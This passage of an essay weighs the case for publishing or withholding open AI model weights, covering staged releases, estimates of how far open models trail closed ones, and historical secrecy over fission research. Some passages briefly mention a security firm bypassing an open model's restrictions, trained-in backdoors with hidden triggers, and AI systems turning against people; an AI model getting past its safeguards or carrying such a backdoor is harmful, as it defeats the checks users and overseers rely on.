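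Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories write that open models let small firms, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without training a model themselves or paying top prices for routine tasks. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this defence the one surprising part of the letter. OpenAI signed the letter even though it had accused Chinese developers of improperly distilling its models.

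The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer can't control weights after publishing them, and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that closed models can also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders can't detect, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. But they discuss attackers only in connection with cybersecurity and never mention biological weapons, where the case for withholding is strongest.

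Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that wider use of capable models, open or closed, increases demand for its chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Debut X Post*. Google's and OpenAI's positions are harder to explain by commercial interest because, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out, they still depend on selling closed models. The safety arguments are also older than the letter, and some of the people who make them have no commercial stake.

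### Models for defenders

Huang wrote in his first post on X that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity". A security team with its own copy of a model can use it without anyone's permission, just as an attacker can use a modified one. A team that relies on a closed service needs the provider's permission, and the service may mistake the team's work for an attack, as happened to Hugging Face after the July break-in. The provider may also raise its prices, retire the model or stop serving the team's country.

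Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, adds that defenders far outnumber attackers. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that most people would use powerful models to create and protect. He asks how much safer we would feel if the world's leading academics in computer security and bioweapons could all work with the full models, rather than only a handful of people at one company.

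Adding more people helps more in some fields than in others. One programmer who finds a flaw in widely used software can fix it for everyone who installs the update. But with vaccines, Amodei's example, a thousand additional designers would not make the clinical trials or the factories a thousand times faster.

Closed developers could also make exceptions for defenders they trust. Hugging Face could have done its investigation with a closed model if the vendor had lifted the guardrails for it. Such exceptions would help large security companies, but a small hospital abroad might have trouble proving it deserves one, and the vendor would still decide who counts as a defender.

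Defenders therefore have a good reason to want a capable model under their own control. It's less clear that they need the most capable one. They would need it if attackers had it too, but attackers are much more likely to have it if someone publishes the weights.

### Inspection and repair

A researcher using only a closed service mostly sees the model's answers. With the weights, she can also record what happens inside the model, change individual values there and observe the effect, or retrain it. Howard quotes AI policy groups at Stanford and Princeton, who told the US government that outside experts can find security flaws in open models more easily. The letter's signatories compare this to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and which strangers have examined and improved for decades.

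The comparison works well for accidental faults. If a model gives bad medical advice or discriminates against some group, its users want a better version and will install one. Misuse is different because the user may like the fault. Someone who wants help with a weapon has no reason to switch from a model that helps to one that refuses.

Finding a problem also doesn't mean that anyone fixes it. Mindgard, an AI security company, bypassed the restrictions on Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had received no reply, according to CBS News.

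Weights are also much harder to read than source code, because they consist of billions of numbers that no programmer can go through line by line. Huang says many fears about hidden backdoors in Chinese models are "a misconception". A backdoor is behavior that a developer has trained into a model and that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Researchers are more likely to find a backdoor if they have the weights, but if they find nothing, they may have missed the trigger.

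Open release probably makes models more reliable for people who want reliable models. It does less to protect against people who want dangerous ones, although researchers can study an open model to learn how to build better safeguards for the next one.

### Restrictions and honest users

*Open Questions On Open Weights* reports a slogan used by open-weight supporters: "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". If a model were prohibited, law-abiding companies would stop using it, but criminals could keep using copies they already had or get them from countries that hadn't prohibited it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly argues that restricting access may favor large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

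The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, goes further and argues that the greater risk "right now" is the harm restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. It cites a January 2026 study in which open models reached over 90 per cent of the capabilities of closed ones, so users would lose a lot if they lost access to open models. But the same result suggests that dangerous capabilities won't stay exclusive to closed models for long. Cato's claim about the present and Bostrom's hypothesis about technologies that don't exist yet could also both be true.

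The slogan about outlaws comes from the debate on guns in the United States, where hundreds of millions of guns are already in circulation. It applies to models that people have already downloaded. Outlaws can't download a model that nobody has published, so they would have to steal it or train their own. They could fall back on older models, but the restriction would still have succeeded if those models weren't dangerous enough to matter.

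Mishcon de Reya's point about sophisticated actors also doesn't cover unsophisticated ones, who matter most in the Type-1 argument. A skilled, well-funded group may well get around a restriction, but Amodei's "disturbed loner" has been harmless so far because he isn't sophisticated. A restriction that stops only people like him could still prevent a catastrophe.

The objection is much stronger when several developers can build the dangerous model. Suppose ten can, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of withholding it. The chance that all ten withhold it is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. In that case, one company that keeps its weights private adds little to anyone's safety, except perhaps by delaying the danger. A country that bans its businesses from using foreign models adds even less, as Amodei himself says.

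### When a few hold the most powerful AI

Howard's July 2023 essay replies to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. He begins by observing that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will do no harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a narrow service built around it.

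The employees who run the service would still have the full model, and so would anyone who managed to steal it. They could use it to build better models faster than everyone else. Everyone who cares about power would then try to get the weights through theft, bribery or blackmail, or work their way into the companies and government departments that control them. Howard fears a society of "haves" and "have-nots" in which some groups become stronger than any state. He believes that differences in power this large usually end in subservience or violence.

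Howard applies this argument only to a future in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. If progress stops earlier, he thinks licensing would be a fairly minor mistake. He and the people who want to withhold weights therefore share an important assumption about how powerful AI will be, but they disagree about whom to fear. Howard trusts the good sense of society at large, while they fear the few people who lack it.

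A large lead in AI can create a Type-2a vulnerability, in which the danger comes from powerful actors. Suppose one state is far ahead, and its rival expects to be helpless within two years. The rival has a reason to attack the leader's data centers while it still can. The leader can foresee this, which gives it a reason to strike first. Neither government has to want destruction for its own sake. If the rival could download a model nearly as good as the leader's, it would have less to fear from waiting.

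But when competitors are close together, each has more reason to neglect safety to stay ahead, which was Bostrom's main worry about openness in 2017. Publishing weights might therefore make a preventive attack less likely and reckless development more likely. Nobody has a good estimate of which effect is larger. Keeping AI within a few companies doesn't seem to prevent a race either. Willison recounts that on 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development, because they feared the effects of competition.

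Much of Howard's worry is that a government or company could use AI to rule everyone else. A world ruled this way might avoid war and never suffer devastation in Bostrom's sense, but the domination could still be one of the worst things that ever happened. This worry doesn't depend on whether the world has a Type-2a vulnerability.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to avoid both catastrophe and domination by speeding up technologies that make defence easier or spread power, ahead of those that make attack easier or concentrate power. He first set out this approach in *My techno-optimism*, an essay Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) restates it under the name "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

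Buterin distrusts central control because "the center is often itself the source of risk". He points out that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic (its origin is still disputed) and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He considers militaries the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and expects governments to exempt their own militaries from safety rules. He also rejects Bostrom's illustration of how far preventive policing might have to go, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to analyze.

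Yet Buterin doesn't believe that spreading power is enough. He writes that where attack is easier than defence, a decentralized world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking permanent control as its protector. Here he concedes much of Bostrom's case. He thinks decentralization is safe when defences are strong, so his philosophy doesn't support publishing a model regardless of what it can do.

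### What weights do without computing power

It's also doubtful that open weights spread much power. Suppose a model needs eight chips to run, and a company with access to it has 100,000. Even before the weights are published, the company can run 12,500 copies and set them all to work on research, hacking or propaganda. Publication lets a hobbyist with eight chips run one copy. That copy may be very useful to the hobbyist, but it barely changes the balance of power.

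Training the next model takes even more computing power. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it, so they don't compete with the leading companies. This claim is a little too strong, since they can adapt the model to particular tasks. Amodei's statement for Anthropic uses similar reasoning. He wants to keep powerful chips out of China because he thinks that without them China can't build better models than the United States, whatever happens to the weights. Howard would presumably reply that this leaves the power with a few American companies.

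Howard hoped that volunteers could close the gap by joining their gaming computers over the internet. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, or learned numbers, that independent computer owners trained together without a corporate data center. But DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, has 671 billion. Parameter count is a crude measure of a model, and volunteers may catch up further, but they are still far behind the companies they would have to balance.

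Open weights are more effective against other kinds of control. Howard warns that whoever owns a model people get their information from can influence what they believe and censor what they see. Being able to switch to another model, even a slower and less capable one, gives people some protection from this.

Governments can also put pressure on providers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, writing about the Pentagon's attempt to force its terms on Anthropic, asked whether the Pentagon planned to "coerce and threaten to destroy" every company that refused. A government can coerce a handful of companies much more easily than everyone who has downloaded a model.

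None of these protections requires the most dangerous model. Someone who wants an assistant that doesn't censor the news doesn't need one that can design a pathogen. Concern about concentrated power is therefore a strong reason to publish good models below the dangerous level, but a much weaker reason to publish those above it. Other arrangements could also limit corporate control. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls for a public option in AI, which would reduce people's dependence on companies, though perhaps not on the state.

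### Meta's changes of course

For several years Meta was the largest American company to publish the weights of its best models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also said that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business and that he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed platform, as it had on Apple's.

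Zuckerberg argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can keep small bad actors in check because they have the computing power to run more AI. This is in tension with his hope of spreading power, because a government with enough computing power to defeat criminals who have the same weights can also use it to defeat its citizens. More computing power also would not help against a weapon that has no good defence.

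He later became more cautious, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*) and kept the weights private. In August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights, and Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, 2026).

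People who count on open models to limit the power of large companies depend on large companies to keep publishing them. If the companies stop, people can keep the models they already have, but those will become less and less useful against anyone who owns much newer ones.

### Resilience, and weapons without a defence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a more general reason not to rely on withholding models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to spread over decades because people and organizations change slowly. They would rather strengthen society's ability to limit harm and recover from it (resilience) than try to restrict powerful models to a few trusted organizations (nonproliferation). They think nonproliferation is hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and training gets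 cheaper, and that it makes society more fragile by creating single points of failure.

Phishing illustrates why they would put defences outside the model. A model can write a persuasive email without any information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, but an email filter can catch suspicious messages whichever model wrote them. Howard similarly suggests that if people could make a dangerous pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, securing all such printers would be a big job, but still smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers. This is compatible with Bostrom's view, since he also wants to control DNA synthesis.

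The resilience argument and Bostrom's hypothesis conflict over technologies that allow no adequate defence. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, anyone can build a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, and cities have no equivalent of an email filter to protect them. Resilience works best when the first failures are small enough for society to survive and learn from. Bostrom's premise is that some technology might not allow this, and the history of phishing can't disprove it.

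Defences that stop one virus can fail against a more contagious one. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends within two months because buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus, and 60 per cent of people wear masks when the device beeps and stay home if they test positive. Suppose, for illustration, that each patient would normally infect three others, that filters halve this, and that the 60 per cent who cooperate cut their share of the remaining transmission by 80 per cent. Each patient then infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.52, or about 0.8 others, and the outbreak dies out. If the virus were as contagious as measles, each patient would normally infect around 15 others. The same measures would reduce that to 3.9, and the virus would keep spreading.

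*Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a warning should come before a catastrophe, because AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and an attack that kills two people would be enough to make governments act. The essay admits that this fails if attacks are rare and AI improves quickly. In the earlier illustration, with 1 million people able to attack, there was on average one attempt a year. If models went from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold within one year, there would be a 37 per cent chance of no attempt, and so no warning, in that time. With 100,000 people able to attack, the chance would be 90 per cent. Open weights also make a late warning more harmful, because a government that blocks further releases still can't recall the models already released.

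Buterin would accept a form of central control to give people time to build the air filters, secure computers and other defences that his approach depends on. If milder rules proved insufficient, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could require weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. He regards this as a stopgap, since a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do about five years earlier.

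## The argument for staged release, and how much time a delay buys

People on both sides of the dispute accept to some degree that delaying the spread of a dangerous capability helps even if it will spread anyway, provided somebody uses the time. Buterin's pause is a drastic form of this idea. In a staged release, a developer gives a model to selected users first and to everyone later, so that defenders can prepare. This works if the defences are ready before the delay ends.

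Bostrom makes the general argument in the vulnerable world paper. He recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection comes first, a principle he calls differential technological development. Suppose a simple way to make a deadly virus would arrive in 2035 and a good defence against it in 2040. Delaying the method by six years would prevent the disaster, and so would developing the defence six years sooner. The delay doesn't have to be permanent, which fits Bostrom's view that secrecy is a stopgap at best.

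### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she expects nonproliferation to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and she thinks it would also become very intrusive. But new capabilities take time to spread. Toner calls the interval between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and she wants society to use it to build defences.

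Toner's position is closer to the case for withholding weights than her title suggests. The buffer exists only because the leading companies keep their best weights private. If they published every new model on the day they finished it, nobody would have much time to adapt. She objects to plans that depend on stopping the spread for good.

Lawfare has published a blunter version of the argument. It says governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and that keeping such models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". It says governments should concentrate instead on securing their own and private computer systems, which it admits will take a great deal of work. But that work takes time, and a country that gave up on delaying the spread of these models would have less of it.

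In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues look more closely at how to use the time a delay provides. They distinguish between measures that avoid a harmful use of AI, those that defend against it once somebody tries it, and those that remedy the damage. For a cyberattack on a hospital, the threat of prosecution might deter the attacker, up-to-date software might keep him out, and offline backups would let the hospital recover if he got in. None of these measures requires control over the model he used, though backups are of little use after a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale.

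In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers of openness, with each model's tier depending on a risk assessment. Developers would publish a model's weights if they had credible evidence that its risks could be controlled, and would restrict or withhold them if there were credible threats of misuse. The scheme divides responsibility among developers and funders, the institutes that test models and set thresholds, and the governments that enforce the rules and invest in preparedness.

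The tiers are meant for advanced general-purpose models. The ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 varied in size by a factor of about 400, and Özcan and colleagues see no sense in treating them all alike.

The demand for demonstrated safety is open to Krueger's objection that tests can show danger but not safety. A staged release only partly solves this problem. The first users may discover what the model can do, but they are people the developer has chosen to trust. If they cause no harm for three months, that is little evidence of what attackers would do with the weights.

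The right tier for a model can also change. A model that finds flaws in hospital software is less dangerous once hospitals have fixed those flaws. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts society's resilience among the factors that determine how dangerous a release is, along with the model's abilities, who might misuse it and the conditions in which it runs. It also calls for precautions to begin at a lower level of measured danger if the developer plans to publish the weights, because nobody can recall them afterward. Several of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its leading models, so this caution doesn't come only from companies that sell closed models.

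### Three staged releases

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then the company had found no strong evidence of misuse.

This outcome fits the theory that the delay worked, but it also fits the theory that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, which looks more likely now that far better models are free to download. The episode is better evidence that outsiders can cut a delay short. In August 2019, six months into OpenAI's carefully planned release, two young computer scientists from Brown University published their own replication of the full model before OpenAI had released the original, using computing worth about $50,000.

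Anthropic tried something similar with a far more capable model. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It gave selected defenders access through a program called Project Glasswing. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues 2026), Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that turns software flaws into working attacks) from start to finish on its own. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

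That is a count of flaws found, not flaws fixed. A flaw remains dangerous until somebody writes a fix and people install it. Even a count of fixes wouldn't show how many machines had become safer, because one flaw in a widely used program may affect millions of machines while another affects a few hundred.

Z.ai's staged release was much shorter. In August 2026 the company said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners could use the model in the meantime, in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, some in the core of the Linux operating system.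 It published that figure on the day it announced the delay, so the figure isn't evidence of what the delay achieved.

Z.ai then released the weights, so the controls that depended on its own servers protected people for only two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no end date and require organizations to register to use the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

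### How far open models trail closed ones

A closed developer's delay lasts at most until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Several organizations have estimated how long that takes, and their estimates range from three to ten months, largely because the organizations measure different things.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by three months on average since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average gap of four months. It measures the gap by taking the best open model on each day and finding the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better.

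This test is generous to open models. An open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the simulated reruns of the data, so it may well still be worse. If its score has to be strictly higher, the gap grows from four months to six.

The size of the measured gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks by people who run one of them, finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers of open models may be training on the public questions or tuning their models to them, which would make the models look better than they are. But some of the private results may exaggerate the gap. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores, and OpenAI has had access to most of the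 problems in one of the private mathematics tests.

For Project Glasswing, the gap in hacking ability matters more than the gap in general ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short tasks and on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two open models from 2026 between 4 and 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed one of the same models, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. It found that the model's cyber ability was similar to that of a closed model from February, and its overall ability to that of one from December.

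The Decoder describes a study in which Lyptus Research used 291 offensive tasks and found that open models were 5.7 months behind the best models. The length of tasks the best models could handle had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models were about one doubling behind and could manage attacks roughly half as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the newest estimate, using Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks to place GLM-5.3.

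| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | General ability, many benchmarks | 3 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | The same | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 |
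| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Lyptus Research | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |

All of these estimates give the age of the closed models that today's open models can match. A defender who has just received a powerful new model wants to know how long open models will take to match it, which nobody can measure in advance. The two figures will be similar if progress is steady, but the wait could be longer if the new model is an unusually large advance.

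Mythos Preview was such an advance. Epoch AI found it about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index. If open models had stayed five months behind the trend, they would have needed about a year to match Mythos Preview. In July 2026 they were still some way behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, then stronger than GLM-5.2, didn't achieve full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit tasks. The most capable closed models achieved it in an average of 20.

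GLM-5.3 came a month later, and by late September Fasano and colleagues wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview had "now arrived". If so, Glasswing's defenders had a little under five months between the April announcement and the publication of the weights. Barry's estimate implies a longer delay. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared, so GLM-5.3 had probably not caught up with it on Epoch's index. Both could be right in a sense, since a model can build complete exploits without being as good at it as Mythos Preview, and a somewhat weaker model may be good enough for an attacker.

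Epoch's comparisons include only models with enough public test results, and Epoch notes that the leading closed companies don't always release their best models. The gap between open models and the strongest models inside companies may therefore be larger than the table shows, and it may grow if companies hold back more of their work. But the extra gap helps defenders only if they can use those internal models.

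*Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that closed models will stay about six months ahead of open ones, as it says they have for several years. It is mainly about AI systems that turn against people. If developers had made their closed models trustworthy, people would have six months to use them to prepare for untrustworthy open ones. Six months is a reasonable guess for the lead, given the estimates, but whether it is enough depends on the danger.

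### What sets the length of the gap

Computing power explains only part of the lead, and having more of it doesn't keep a company ahead for long. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, a figure it calls speculative. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, yet it scores nearly the same on the general index, 148 to GPT-5's 150. The computation needed to reach roughly that level had fallen by a factor of about eleven in under six months.

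Distillation also shortens the lead, because when a company sells access to its model, rivals can use the model's answers to help train their own. Limiting access to a few trusted defenders gives rivals fewer answers to train on, so a staged release may lengthen the lead a little as well as give defenders time to use it. Theft would end the lead immediately for whoever had the stolen weights.

Z.ai didn't necessarily need another model's weights or answers. According to Axios, it trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Other companies can come up with the same method, and once one of them has shown that a capability is possible, the rest know their own efforts are likely to succeed. They can learn this from an announcement like the one about Mythos Preview, even if no one outside the company ever gets the model's weights or answers.

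The gap also shrinks if the leaders slow down. Axios notes that some American companies have delayed releases over security risks while Chinese developers press ahead. A company that withholds a model from everyone, including defenders, uses up part of the defenders' head start. Project Glasswing avoided this by giving defenders the model during the delay.

After a model is published, the cost of running it can still deter some people. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Their argument is more convincing for people who want to retrain such a model or run it on their own machines than for those who rent access from a hosting company. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and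 $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was also the weakest of the three on this test, but even $85 would deter few would-be attackers.

### One developer is enough

A delay also requires every capable developer to take part. The Centre for Future Generations points out that each developer alone decides whether to release an open-weight model, with no shared standards to guide the decision. One company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equivalent one after little testing.

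Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe the underlying problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everybody. Each honestly estimates how much good the action would do, and some estimates are too high. The person with the most optimistic estimate acts, so the group acts more often than it should. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them overestimates the benefit by enough to act wrongly.

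In the earlier example of ten developers, each with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so is about 65 per cent. With five developers it is 41 per cent, and with twenty it is 88 per cent. None of them has to be reckless for this to happen. To bring the combined risk for the group of ten down to 10 per cent, each developer would have to cut its own chance of error to about 1 per cent.

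The three philosophers recommend that people in this position defer to the group to some extent, for example by acting only if most of the others agree. In the illustration, if the ten developers err independently, the chance that at least six would wrongly favor release is about one in 7,000. Real developers read the same test results and face similar commercial pressure, so they will often be wrong together. The chance that at least one releases would then be lower than 65 per cent, but a vote would also offer less protection. If they all profit from releasing, a majority may favor it for that reason.

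The curse also affects timing. Suppose every developer intends to wait, but each picks its release date at random within the next year. A single developer would wait six months on average. With ten, the first release would come after an average of 12 ÷ 11 months, or about five weeks, and the other nine developers' longer waits would add no further delay. Shared standards like those Özcan and colleagues propose could therefore add more delay than extra caution by any one company.

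### What defenders can do with five months

Suppose half of the machines that still have a given flaw are repaired every three months. After a head start of *t* months, the share still exposed is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/3. A five-month head start, roughly what Project Glasswing had if GLM-5.3 ended it, leaves 0.5^1.67, or about 31 per cent, exposed. If a million machines had the flaw at the start, around 315,000 would still have it when attackers got a comparable model.

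The rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Large companies can often update their computers within days, while a hospital may run equipment that it can't easily switch off to update.

| Head start | Still exposed if half are fixed every 3 months | Still exposed if half are fixed every 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 weeks | 90% | 97% |
| 4 months | 40% | 79% |
| 5 months | 31% | 75% |
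| 7 months | 20% | 67% |
| 10 months | 10% | 56% |

Z.ai's two-week delay accomplishes little by itself, though it could still matter for a few severe flaws that the security partners hurried to fix. If repairs are quick, a seven-month gap between open and closed models is clearly better than a four-month one, so the disagreement among estimates of that gap matters in practice.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that defenders can start installing a patch as soon as they get the model. They first have to find the flaw, and the software's maintainers have to write the patch. If this takes two of the five months, only three are left for installation, and half of the machines remain exposed. Some machines will also never be patched. If a tenth never are, and the rest are patched at the three-month rate for the full five months, the exposed share rises from 31 to 38 per cent.

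Fixing a flaw can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Chmura expects Mythos-class models to shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, and to bring more attacks on known flaws that haven't been fixed everywhere. Machines without the update could then be in more danger than before anyone found the flaw. Fixing flaws still makes sense if attackers will soon have a model that would find them anyway, but installing updates quickly becomes more important.

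Defenders will have to keep fixing flaws, because a stronger model will find some that Mythos Preview missed and programmers keep writing new ones. If defenders get five months after each new closed model before open models catch up, then at the assumed rate about a third of the machines will still be exposed each time. That may be tolerable for ordinary cybercrime, which society already survives, but less so for attacks on power grids or water supplies.

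A new pathogen would leave defenders in a much worse position. Scientists published the Covid virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the first Western regulators authorized a vaccine that December. This was extraordinarily fast, but a five-month head start would have run out about six months before that authorization, and most of the world's population waited even longer for a dose. The vaccine makers also knew which virus they were fighting. Defenders with early access to a model that could design pathogens would have to guess which of many pathogens an attacker might choose, whereas defenders looking for software flaws can search the same program as the attacker.

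Defences that work against many pathogens, such as filtered air and controls on DNA synthesis, don't require a government to guess which one to prepare for, but they are slow to build. If a country fitted air filters in 5 per cent of its buildings each year, a five-month head start would cover about 2 per cent of them. A government that waits until a leading model has the capability will have started years too late for this kind of danger.

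## Earlier decisions to publish or withhold dangerous knowledge

Scientists and governments were deciding whether to publish dangerous knowledge long before language models existed, and some of those decisions are old enough to have had consequences. The useful facts about each case are what was at stake, who decided, who would have reached the knowledge anyway, and what followed. It is harder to tell from the outcome whether the decision was right, because a bad decision can turn out well.

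### Szilard and Joliot-Curie

Szilard tried to stop his colleagues from publishing, and he came close to succeeding. By January 1939 physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If the atom released more neutrons as it split, these could split other atoms and might start a chain reaction. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls wanting physicists in England, France and America to discuss this privately and publish nothing if uranium did release these neutrons. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French work, to warn him about bombs and tell him that a cable might follow.

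The historian Spencer Weart reconstructs what happened next in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the news that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Nobody had yet published how many, and a chain reaction depended on the number. On 31 March Szilard's friends cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support. Even Enrico Fermi, who had answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first proposed secrecy, had agreed to hold back a paper. Joliot-Curie replied that his opinion was "to publish now". On 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate of three to four neutrons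 per split atom.

Joliot-Curie's colleagues later remembered several reasons for publishing. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and if others published first, his team might lose the money it needed for nuclear power research. He also didn't think that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. An American press report had wrongly suggested that the main discovery was already public, and a bomb seemed many years away.

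The French believed that physicists everywhere were working on the same question. According to Weart, only one other group, at Columbia University in New York, was doing a similar experiment. The French paper persuaded many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and others wrote to the German education ministry and war office. Weart concludes that publication set off official research programs in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

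Secrecy worked better in 1940, when Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. Fermi wanted to publish, but a senior colleague at Columbia asked him not to. German scientists measured the same quantity, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen but never obtained enough of it. In the summer of 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee of scientists, which held back the sensitive ones without any government order. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission. He concluded that the Americans were probably building a bomb, and he warned Stalin.

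Germany never got a bomb, but one reason may have been that other people withheld a result, so its failure doesn't show that Joliot-Curie's decision to publish was harmless. It's also unclear whether withholding his results would have made the world safer, since publishing them alerted Britain as well as Germany. Secrecy couldn't have lasted in any case. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of spies, and Bostrom notes that without them it would have needed only another year or two. But a delay of that length could have mattered a great deal during a world war.

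### The bird flu papers

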